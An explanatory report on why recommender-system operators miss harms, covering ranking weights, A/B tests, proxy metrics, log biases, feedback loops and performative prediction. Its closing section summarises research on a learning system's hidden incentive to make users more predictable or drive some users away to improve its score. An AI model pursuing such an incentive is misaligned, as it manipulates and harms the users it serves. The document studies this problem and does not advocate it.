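# Why the operators of recommender systems often cannot see the harm their systems do

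## How recommender systems are trained, tuned and judged

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show a particular person next. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, the home pages of video apps and the rows of suggested products in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, relying on what the company has on record about the user, the items and the moment.

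The operators of recommender systems are the companies that build, tune and run them. They can't ask hundreds of millions of people whether last night's videos did them any good, so they rely mostly on counting how many people clicked, liked, shared, kept watching and came back the next day. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviours that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. That correlation is a working assumption and can fail, so a system may do harm while its engagement numbers go up. Whether anyone at the company notices depends on how the system learns and how the staff decide what to change.

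### One recommendation, start to finish

When a user opens a social app, the system runs through a series of stages before the first post appears. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs these stages from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Details differ between companies, but the basic design is the same.

Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Too many items still remain to examine closely, so a fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts them to about 500, though the figure varies. According to Google's course for developers, YouTube goes from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) gives roughly 1,000 out of billions for that image-saving site. X, formerly Twitter, has two main sources of candidates. According to the documentation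 that X (2026) published with its code, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another turns the user's history and everyone else's posts into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's.

Next, a ranking model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it, linger on it or report it. X's documentation lists fifteen such actions. The model is trained on the operator's own logs, which cover a huge number of past cases in which a user saw a post at a certain time and did or did not like it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit those cases as closely as possible. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares this, with reservations, to the work of an actuary. An insurer sets a driver's premium using the records of similar drivers, much as the model rates a post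 by how similar users responded to similar posts.

The model is trained to predict accurately. If it gives a group of users a 20% chance of liking a post, and about one in five of them likes it, the prediction counts as accurate regardless of how the post affects them.

### Working out a score

The system now has a string of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The standard solution multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

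score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

The operator sets the weights, or sets the goal an algorithm uses to find them. The weights reflect how much the company wants each kind of response, and a response that signals dislike gets a negative weight. In the example here, two posts compete for the top of one user's feed, and the probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −100.

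| | Friend's holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| P(reply) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P(report) | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Score, reply weight 2 | 0.219 | 0.120 |
| Score, reply weight 10 | 0.299 | 0.440 |

With a reply weight of 2, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.219 and the argument scores 0.06 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.12, so the photo ranks first. If an engineer raises the reply weight to 10, the argument ranks first, as it does at any weight above 5.3. The ranking model still outputs the same probabilities for the same user and posts. Across the whole network, this change to one number in a settings file raises posts that tend to start an exchange relative to posts that people merely like.

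Real weights are usually secret, but X published its own in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the *predicted probability* that this viewer will take that action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large multiplier to affect the score at all. X's developers added a note to the code explaining this after people started repeating that one report wipes out 468 likes. X's weights for the three actions in the invented example would put the argument ahead of the photo, 0.183 to 0.148, though the real formula has many more terms.

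Thorburn and colleagues found that companies set these weights in several ways. Some operators let an algorithm search for the weights that maximise one overriding quantity, such as the share of users who keep coming back. Some give different users different weights. Operators also revise weights when the screen changes, because if designers make the like button bigger, more people press it and each like means less. X's code apparently contains a revision much like the one in the table. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, but it is a weak source, a personal blog's AI-assisted reading of the code.

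The weighted sum is only the core of the ranking. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and operators also add terms that lower the rank of, for instance, news that is probably low-quality. A re-ranking step then adjusts the whole list so that no single author or topic fills it. X, for example, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author. The platform then shows the top items, often with advertisements between them, which a separate recommender chooses.

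Then the user reacts or scrolls past, and the system logs that too. Under the new reply weight she sees more arguments than she used to. She replies to a few of them, and those replies join the data for the next round of training, which now holds more of her behaviour around arguments and less of it around holiday photos. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the model that makes the next recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) warns that even small distortions can compound as this repeats, and notes that designers have not traditionally treated recommendation as a process that unfolds in this way. Engineers do know about the loop, though. *Related Pins at Pinterest* describes a component that memorises past engagement, and accepts the feedback loops it creates because it raises engagement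 significantly.

### How a change reaches users

Reading a recommender system's weights does not reveal how they affect people. When Twitter released an earlier engagement formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made this point about the code's boost for paying subscribers. The boost's effect on a post's reach depended on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know how large the effect was, provided it had run an experiment to measure it.

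So operators run experiments. Stray and colleagues, who include staff from Meta, Google and Spotify, describe a typical sequence, though they caution that it matches no particular company. Suppose the feed team wants to raise the reply weight from 2 to 10.

The easiest check is offline evaluation, which uses past data and doesn't affect users. The team re-scores old sessions with the new weight and checks whether the posts people engaged with would have ranked higher. To test a new ranking model, engineers hold back part of the logs during training and measure how well the model predicts that part. The Netflix Prize, a contest of the late 2000s that scored entries on the accuracy of their predictions, did much to establish this practice. De Pasquale and colleagues note that earlier researchers had often supplemented accuracy figures with user studies that asked about trust, usefulness and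 satisfaction.

If the offline figures look good, the team runs an A/B test. The operator gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps a comparable group on the old one, and compares the groups' average results. A/B tests have flaws, but because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the change, at least for the outcomes measured and the time the test ran.

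Suppose that after two weeks a dashboard of the results shows replies up 4%, time spent up 0.5%, return visits flat and reports up 1%. Replies are the target, and reports are a guardrail, a quantity that the change may not worsen by more than a set amount, say 2%. The change passes because replies rose and reports stayed within that limit.

The operator then holds a meeting to decide whether to launch the change. If every metric has improved, there is little to discuss. If some have improved and others have worsened, Stray and colleagues write, internal stakeholders negotiate how much of one metric to give up for another. If the change is approved, the operator gradually extends it to more users while continuing to monitor it, and may set new guardrails so that other teams do not accidentally undo the gain.

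All the numbers on that dashboard are proxy metrics, quantities that an operator measures and optimises in place of the thing that matters. The company hopes for conversation that people value, but it counts replies, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Stray and colleagues think a measurement rarely captures a value fully. In their example, if older people read more slowly, they spend longer on each item, so a metric based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target, as when teachers who face consequences for test scores begin to teach to the test.

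### Who sees which numbers

Large companies divide the work roughly as follows. Engineers who build the ranking model watch its prediction errors. The product team that runs the feed follows the A/B test and, according to Stray and colleagues, typically chooses the metrics too. Moderation staff see rule violations, user reports and appeals. User researchers have the surveys and interviews, which provide most of what the company knows about how people feel. The executive or committee that approves a launch gets a summary limited to the metrics that someone chose to include.

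Companies mostly don't disclose what earns each of these groups bonuses and promotions. Stray and colleagues note that there is little public documentation even of how companies build a value such as diversity into a recommender. But if a team's goal for the quarter is to increase return visits, a launch that increases them counts as success, and harm that neither the goal nor the guardrails cover doesn't count against the team. A researcher who wants to delay the launch has to make the case with evidence that is usually slower to gather and less exact than the dashboard's. This reasoning doesn't establish how far any given company works this way, and some plainly consider well-being measures when deciding whether to launch.

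### What counts as a safety concern

Social media companies have mostly treated safety as moderation, which means finding and removing items that break the rules. This report looks more widely, at four kinds of harm. The first is compulsive use, where people spend more time on a service than they want to and find it hard to stop. The second is exposure to harmful material, including material that breaks no rule. A single dieting video may be harmless, but four hundred in a month can harm a teenager with an eating disorder. Moderation can miss this because it judges videos one at a time. The third is lower well-being, which covers a person's worse mood, sleep, health or relationships, whatever content they saw. The fourth is a change in what a person wants, caused by what the system showed them and made without their consent.

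A change in a user's tastes is not always a harm. Recommendations change tastes all the time, and people are often glad of it, as when someone comes to love jazz through a music app. The worrying changes are those the person did not agree to and might have refused if asked, and nobody has a clear test for them. Deferring to the user does not settle every case either. Stray and colleagues ask whether an operator that can infer a user's eating disorder, and has research showing that dieting videos make it worse, may or even must withhold those videos when the user plainly wants to watch them.

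### Three ways an effect can stay out of sight

If a dashboard shows no harm, there may be none, or too little to matter. The people reading it may also have missed harm that exists, which can happen in three ways.

The company may never record the effect. The log for the user on the bus records her reply, the time and the post, but not the bad temper she took into work or her wish that she had read a book instead. More data of the same kind or a cleverer analysis will not reveal these effects, because the logs never contained them. The company would have to ask her or measure something new.

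A company may also record the effect but make a comparison that cannot show it. Its logs record use after midnight to the minute, but if the habit takes a year to form, a two-week test ends too early to detect it. And if the old and new feeds both keep people up equally late, the two groups in the test lose the same amount of sleep. The result correctly shows that the new version is no worse than the old one, but not whether the feed keeps people awake.

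Finally, some staff may see the effect while the executives who approve changes do not. Suppose a researcher surveys users, finds that a sizeable group feels worse after long sessions, and writes a report that circulates only among other researchers. The executives then approve a change based on replies, time spent, return visits and user reports, without knowing what the researcher found. If the findings do reach them and they launch the change anyway, the case is different, because they could see the harm and chose to accept it.

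## What records of clicks and watch time can and cannot show

An operator's log records what people did in more detail than any survey could capture or most users could remember. But to judge from this record whether the feed is good for a user, the operator has to assume that people mostly do what they want to do. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as revealing their preferences.

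### Choosing what one does not want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption that people want whatever they consume, using the example of a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party absent-mindedly eats nearly all the chips, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl alone. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

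Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. If a video or post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets to decide only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as the measure of what is good for the user. This is a stipulation, but most people who have spent an evening on short videos without meaning to would accept it.

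As a simplified case, suppose a user has already opened the app and, after each item, has a fixed chance c of continuing to another. She then sees 1/(1 − c) items on average.

| | Content A | Content B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing after each item | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average items per session | 2 | 5 |
| Net value per item, in her reflective judgement | +1 | −0.2 |
| Net value per session | +2 | −1 |

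The log records the number of items but not their value to the user. An operator who compares the two on engagement will find that B wins by a wide margin, even though B leaves the user worse off after each session than if she had never opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that only wants its users to be happy, and it still makes this mistake because it treats engagement as the sign of happiness.

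The simplified case does leave a question open, which is why anyone would keep opening an app that reliably costs them something. In the full model they wouldn't. The reflective self decides whether to start a session at all, has a fair idea of how it will go, and would refuse content B outright. This version needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what she could have got from spending the same time on something else.
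- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. As long as she wants more, she gains v − W on each item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and each costs her W, but she stays until one of them fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the phases together gives

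items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Wants more, q | Items per session | Net value per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a session of five items is worth 1 to a user if she kept going because the content was hard to stop watching, and 10 if she really wanted to see that much. The operator sees five items in both cases and can't tell from that count how much the session was worth to her.

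Suppose the operator keeps q at 0.5 and makes the content steadily more moreish. Sessions lengthen from two items to six, and every test looks like a success. If p goes above 0.8, the user is better off staying away, so she quits and her engagement drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that, on this path, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value is zero.

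If more gripping content is also more enjoyable, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. In the model, maximising engagement serves users almost perfectly when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But engagement can be misleading even when users have perfect self-control. A long series of instructional videos, where one short video would have done, keeps such a user watching for longer and gives her less value per minute.

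Kleinberg and colleagues' work is theoretical, and they measured no actual feed. They show that session lengths can't separate the good case from the bad one, but not how common the bad one is. They also suggest ways to learn more from behavioural data. If a feed inserts a suggestion to take a break, people who still want more will mostly carry on, so many users leaving at that moment suggests that they had already had enough. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. An operator can run both checks with its existing logs, provided somebody thinks to look and knows what the design change was likely to do.

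### Working out what a click is worth

A click doesn't always mean that the user valued something, but an operator might be able to estimate how often it does. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, when one of them was an intern there, one an employee and one a paid consultant. They assumed that a user either values a notification or doesn't, which Twitter's logs don't directly show. To infer it from the logs, they needed an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning they were prepared to assume. They chose presses of the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

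Clicks on a single button can be used to estimate how often any other behaviour indicates value. Suppose people click "See less often" on 2% of the unwanted notifications they open, whether or not they also reply, and on 0.2% of all the notifications they reply to. Because people never click the button on notifications they value, one in ten of the notifications they reply to must be unwanted, so a reply indicates value nine times out of ten. The same calculation works for a click, a shared link or any combination of behaviours.

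The 2% is hard to find because no log records which notifications were unwanted. Milli and colleagues estimated it using a batch of notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those an algorithm had picked.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data. Starting from an assumed 50% chance that a user valued a notification, a click raised the estimate to 65%, following a link raised it to 84%, and a reply raised it to 93%. An alternative version of the model had lowered the estimate to 32% after a click, as though clicking were evidence of disliking the notification. They traced this to people who open a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often". When they built that habit into the model, the figures became plausible.

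This is more principled than guessing the weights, but it depends heavily on the analysts' judgement. They recognised the 32% as an error because they already had firm expectations about the answer. They checked the results against such expectations, and suggested comparing them with users' survey answers in later work. The 93% for a reply is also somewhat hard to reconcile with their own remark that people sometimes reply because they are angry.

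Another weakness of the anchor is that it, too, is a button pressed in the moment. A user halfway through a long session of content B probably won't press "See less often", because her impulsive self is enjoying it. If she regrets the session the next morning, the method won't detect her regret. The company would have to ask her about it, as some operators and outside researchers have done when comparing clicks with stated preferences.

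### What the system never showed

A log contains people's responses only to the items the system showed them, and nothing about the rest of the catalogue.

Logs record users' reactions only to what the system showed them, which skews offline evaluation. Say the current model showed a user ten videos last night, mostly about cooking, and she watched four of them to the end. An engineer compares two candidate models by checking how many of those four each would have put in its own top ten. One candidate, a light revision of the current model, includes all four. The other would have shown her sailing documentaries and includes only one of the four. She might have loved the documentaries, but they count as misses because the log doesn't show that she wanted them. The revision wins largely because it resembles the model that produced the log. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

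*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that recommender research has a fundamental flaw in its testing: researchers typically reward a model for finding items that a user had already found, when a good recommender should find her better ones. Testing whether a model can predict a user's next click, which is also popular, has the same flaw, because a model can do well by reproducing old habits. The paper criticises academic research, and companies, unlike most academics, can run A/B tests that put a new model's choices in front of real people. But a model that does badly in offline tests may never get an A/B test, and then nobody finds out how users would have responded.

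Statisticians have a partial remedy called inverse propensity weighting. It requires that the old system chose items partly at random and recorded the probability, or propensity, with which it showed each one. The analyst then multiplies every logged response by a weight:

weight = probability that the new system shows the item ÷ probability that the old system showed it

Suppose one slot on a home page held a news clip 90% of the time and a documentary 10% of the time. Over 1,000 visits, users clicked on 180 of the 900 news clips and 50 of the 100 documentaries, so 23% of visits produced a click. A new system would reverse these proportions. To predict its click rate, the analyst gives each click on a news clip a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, and each click on a documentary a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The weighted total is 20 + 450 = 470 clicks, so the analyst can predict that the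 new system would get a click on 47% of visits before anyone has used it.

The method becomes unreliable when the old system rarely showed an item. If the documentary had a probability of one in a thousand, it would appear about once in those 1,000 visits, and a click on it would get a weight of 900. The estimate would be about 92% if that one viewer clicked and about 2% if she didn't. The right answer is still 47%. The estimates would average out to that figure over many such logs, but the operator has only one log. Analysts can cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but this undervalues the items that the old system rarely showed.

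Reweighting fails completely when the old system would never have shown the item, because the formula divides by zero and there is no response to weight. This is true of most of the catalogue for any one user, since a system that sorts by score and shows the top few gives everything else a probability of zero. Whole feeds are harder to evaluate than single slots, because there are roughly 10²⁷ ways to choose and order ten posts from 500 candidates, and almost none of those feeds has ever been shown. Analysts have to simplify, for example by treating each position as independent of the others. Said and colleagues conclude that methods of this type can't properly evaluate a relevant item that the user never had the chance to see.

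An operator can get around this by showing some items at random, as Twitter did with its random notifications. Some of these will be poor recommendations, so operators have a reason to show few of them. Said and colleagues also mention asking users or experts to judge items directly, which they think is promising but hard on a large scale.

The log also makes it hard to tell whether a feed full of dieting videos harms the teenager who watches them. It records that she watches them, but little or nothing about what she would have watched in a feed without them. Good random data and careful weighting would fill part of that gap, but only with an estimate of what she would have clicked.

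### The people who have left

People who stop using a service also stop adding to its log, which can make a deteriorating service look healthier. If a service has 100 users, of whom 60 click four times a day and 40 click ten times, they average 6.4 clicks each. The operator then changes the feed, and 30 of the lighter users leave while everyone else clicks as much as before. Total daily clicks fall 19%, from 640 to 520, but clicks per active user rise 16%, from 6.4 to 7.4, because the remaining clicks are divided among only 70 people.

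Once the operator notices the problem, it is easy to correct. Dividing by the original 100 users lowers the average to 5.2. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the content is hard to stop consuming but has little value. The operator still can't tell from the log why the 30 users left, or whether they are happier now.

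*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) describes a distortion that can remain even when the operator correctly counts the users who leave. Ma, who works at the review site Yelp, models a system in which new users arrive in every period. Existing users leave with a probability that depends on the quality of their recommendations and on a personal tendency to stay or go, which the system can't observe. If nothing changes, the population eventually settles into a steady state in which arrivals balance departures. An operator that tests a new algorithm as soon as it is introduced is therefore testing it on a population that built up under the old one.

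Ma simulates an algorithm that raises recommendation quality by 75% for users whom the system had served badly, and lowers it by 6.25% for users whom it had served well. Quality here is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for something like the share of recommendations that a user clicks. The model's formulas give the following results:

| | Old algorithm | New one, during the test | New one, in the long run |
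|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 100% | rising | 96.5% |

Both metrics in the test favour a launch. The number of users grows for two periods after the launch, then begins to shrink. By the seventh period it is below its pre-launch level, and it never recovers.

This happens because the gains show up sooner than the losses. The well-served users make up three-quarters of the population, and the most loyal of them stay for 16 periods on average. The new algorithm shortens that to about 13.5 periods, but the loss takes many periods to show up in full. The badly served users come and go much faster, so the effect of giving them better recommendations shows up almost at once.

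Ma has no data to show that this has happened anywhere. The effect also requires a mature service that people join and leave freely, and their decision to leave has to depend on its quality. Ma suggests looking at systems whose recommender team was broken up by a layoff or a merger. Such a system may run for a long time with hardly any changes, and its records would then show where it settles.

### Whether return visits settle the matter

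An operator can answer much of this by pointing to return visits. One long session may be a lapse, but someone who has come back every day for a year has had plenty of chances to judge the service and would have left if it were bad for her. On this view, an operator that maximises retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is already maximising value, and the quirks of clicks and watch time hardly matter.

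Several of the models lend this some support. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a visit is better evidence of a user's considered wishes than the tenth video of the evening. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a person uses the service more often when its recommendations are worth enough to her, and eventually stops using it when they regularly fall short. Ma proves that in the long run a new algorithm ends up with more users than the old one exactly when its average quality is higher. But the first two papers assume the connection between value and return, and Ma's "quality" can be a click-through rate, so the proof can't establish that people who stay are better off.

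Some engineers have built recommenders that take into account how soon people return. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) trained one on both return time and how far people browsed, using data in which the average gap between visits was about five days. Ma cites a later short-video recommender that directly aims to shorten the time until users return. Its developers tested it for 150 days and admitted that the relationship between retention and more immediate signals was unclear. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, describes the difficulty of inferring what is useful to people from likes, shares and watch time as a core issue in the debate over whether platforms serve their users' goals. The researchers try to separate usefulness from engagement with statistical models of when events happen.

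A little direct evidence also comes from models that some operators train to predict how a user would answer a survey question about a particular item. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one such model correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the question's wording and the company's definition of retention. The paper identifies no clear public evidence on the point, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' reports.

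Retention is probably better evidence of value than a click, but how much better depends on what it would take to make a person leave. In the worked example, as moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, the value of a session falls from 4 to 0, yet the user keeps coming back throughout. Her return visits show that she gets at least as much from the app as from doing without it, but not that she used to get more. In a real population some people would quit earlier, which would warn an operator who noticed, but the first to leave would tend to be those with better alternatives.

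The argument also holds only if people think before they open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to her, but they note that a video embedded in another service reaches her before she has made any such decision. A phone notification or the habit of opening the app at every bus stop may have much the same effect. Suppose one person opens content B every morning in this way, and another opens content A every morning. Both have perfect retention, but after 30 days the first has seen 150 items and is 30 units worse off, while the second has seen 60 items and is 60 units better off.

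Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model, though they cite research suggesting it may play a major part in overuse. They also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how a person feels both with the substance and without it. An addicted person may come back mainly because staying away has become unpleasant. The models can't show how many daily visits to any particular app are like this, so that would have to be measured.

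Finally, whether people stay depends on W, the value of what else they could do with their time. Take very moreish content, with p = 0.9, and keep v at 3 and q at 0.5. If the user's alternatives are worth 1 in the time it takes to view an item, a session leaves her 5 units worse off and she stays away. If they are worth only 0.5, a session on the same feed leaves her half a unit better off, so she keeps coming back and views 11 items each time. A pupil whose whole class makes plans on one app is in something like the second position, and her alternatives are poor partly because everybody else is on the app.

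Ma explicitly excludes monopolistic platforms whose users stay more or less regardless of quality. The argument from retention is therefore more convincing for a service that people can easily replace, such as one of a dozen recipe apps, than for the network that all of someone's friends use. Retention can also understate a service's benefits, because people sometimes leave a service that has done them good. For example, someone who meets a partner through a dating app and deletes it counts as a lost user.

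## Theory: how a system changes the data it learns from

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how well a log reflects what users value, and they treat users' tastes as fixed. But a recommender also changes the behaviour it records, and it may gradually change users' tastes too. Theorists have studied this feedback loop with equations and simulated users. Their results can show that a harm is possible and what conditions it requires, but not how often it happens.

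### Direct and hidden feedback loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), lists feedback loops among the problems that build up when companies deploy machine learning quickly and put off maintenance. In what the paper calls a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as a recommender does every time it chooses what to show.

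In theory, the right tool for a system that changes the data it learns from is a bandit algorithm, which deliberately tries options it is unsure about in order to learn their value. Sculley and colleagues note that bandits don't necessarily scale to the huge number of items a real system has to choose from, so engineers commonly fit a standard model to the log anyway. Engineers can reduce the damage by showing some items at random, or by keeping the model from influencing part of the data.

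In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other indirectly, through their effects on the world. On a shopping page, one model might choose the products while another chooses the reviews beside them. If engineers improve the first, shoppers start clicking differently on the reviews, and the second model learns from those clicks even though nobody has edited it. The systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' trading models affect each other through share prices. Hidden loops are harder to deal with than direct ones, partly because the team in charge of the reviews has little reason to follow what the product team launches. Both kinds are harder to notice when they work slowly, as they may if the company rarely updates its models.

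*Machine Learning* (2016), a blog post about an earlier paper by the Google team, describes a hidden feedback loop on a news site. One model predicts the share of readers who will click each headline. Another component, which sets the font size, starts using those predictions. Bigger headlines attract more clicks, the model learns to predict more clicks, and the headlines get bigger again.

### A prediction that makes itself come true

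The blog post suggests that the headlines could grow forever. Whether they do depends on how strongly the prediction affects the clicks. Suppose that for one type of headline

click rate = 0.3 + 0.5 × predicted click rate

If the model predicts no clicks, the headline appears in small print and 30% of readers click it. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the prediction enlarges the print enough to raise the click rate by five points. The first model predicts 30%, which was the correct rate before the font size depended on the model. The operator then retrains the model repeatedly, each time setting the prediction to the click rate in the latest log.

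| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Part of it due to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Second | 45% | 52.5% | 22.5 points |
| Third | 52.5% | 56.25% | 26.25 points |
| Fourth | 56.25% | 58.1% | 28.1 points |
| After many more | 60% | 60% | 30 points |

The prediction settles at 60% because raising it by one percentage point raises the click rate by only half a point, so each retraining halves the remaining gap between the prediction and 60%. If the click rate rose by a full point or more, the prediction would climb until every reader clicked.

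The model is perfectly calibrated at 60%, meaning that its predicted click rate matches the actual one. But the model causes half of the clicks, and the current log doesn't show this. A site whose readers clicked 60% of the time regardless of font size would produce the same log.

To catch models that go wrong, the Google team recommended checking that predicted outcomes match observed ones overall. They called this a surprisingly useful diagnostic, though far from a complete test. On the news site, the check would fail at first, because the model predicted that 30% of readers would click and 45% did. Engineers usually respond to such a mismatch by retraining the model. Retraining shrinks the mismatch until the check passes, while the model's influence on readers doubles from 15 percentage points to 30.

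The operator could still find the influence if somebody looked for it. The easiest way is to pick a random group of readers and set their font as though the prediction were 50%. Their click rate would be 55%, and the analyst could recover the whole formula from that rate and the other readers' rate. The old logs would also work if the company had kept each model's predictions and nothing else had changed. Without either comparison, a click rate that rises from 45% to 60% looks like growing interest in the news.

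The same formula would apply if the model changed readers' tastes instead of the font size. A system that predicts a teenager will watch dieting videos shows her more of them. If this makes her more interested in dieting, she watches more, and the log then contains a prediction that came true.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of this situation in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Their first example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention recommendations, which are predictions that shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

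In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the engineer picks. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ. They score each model by its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it produces once deployed. The model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produced. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model.

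The 60% model on the news site is stable but not optimal. With squared error as the loss, a prediction p and an actual click rate r give an average loss of r − 2rp + p². Since r is 0.3 + 0.5p, this comes to

PR(p) = 0.3 − 0.1p

So the loss keeps falling as the prediction rises, from 0.24 for the stable model to 0.20 for a model that always predicts 100%. The second model is badly calibrated, because only 80% of readers click under it. But a headline that 80% of people click is easier to predict than one that 60% click, and this lowers the loss by more than the poor calibration raises it.

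"Optimal" here refers to predictive loss, not to what is good for the reader. Under the optimal model, 50 of every 80 clicks are caused by the prediction, compared with 30 of every 60 under the stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they bring about. An operator that succeeded at this could end up influencing its users more.

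Ordinary retraining doesn't move towards the optimum here. If the operator starts with a prediction of 100%, the next models predict 80%, 70% and 65%, and later predictions continue falling towards 60%. Each retraining fits the model to the latest log without accounting for how the new prediction will change the next log.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough in response to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. For example, a navigation app might send all drivers away from any road it predicts will be jammed. The road empties, so the retrained app predicts an empty road. Everyone then drives there, and the next model predicts a jam.

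They also prove that, for some common types of loss, stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak. If raising the prediction by one point raised the click rate by only a twentieth of a point, the stable prediction would be 31.6% and the optimal one 30.6%. With the news site's influence of one half, the theorem guarantees only that the two predictions differ by no more than 50 points, and they actually differ by 40. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a worse example, in which the methods that find stable models arrive at the model with the *highest* performative risk.

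The operator can check whether the present model is stable using only that model's log. To check whether it is optimal, the operator needs to know what people would have done under a different model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. Logging a billion more readers of 60% headlines would not solve this problem, because it would only confirm the 60% more precisely.

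### Incentives that a learning method doesn't pick up

On the news site, a model could lower its loss by pushing readers towards behaviour that is easier to predict, but retraining never finds this strategy. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked what might cause a system to find it. They start with a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by getting better at prediction or by making its users more predictable.

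Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learning system's input data that the system itself has caused. In a recommender it has two main forms. The mix of users may change, for example when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates, or the same users may develop different interests. Some systems are meant to cause ADS. A collision alarm changes its own data whenever a driver hears it and brakes, because the crash it predicted doesn't happen.

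Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learning method if that method, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way.

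If some types of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the rest away. A training method that measures only the next click can't detect this incentive. One that compares results over a longer period might, but training may still not favour versions of the system that happen to drive those users away, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles make people leave.

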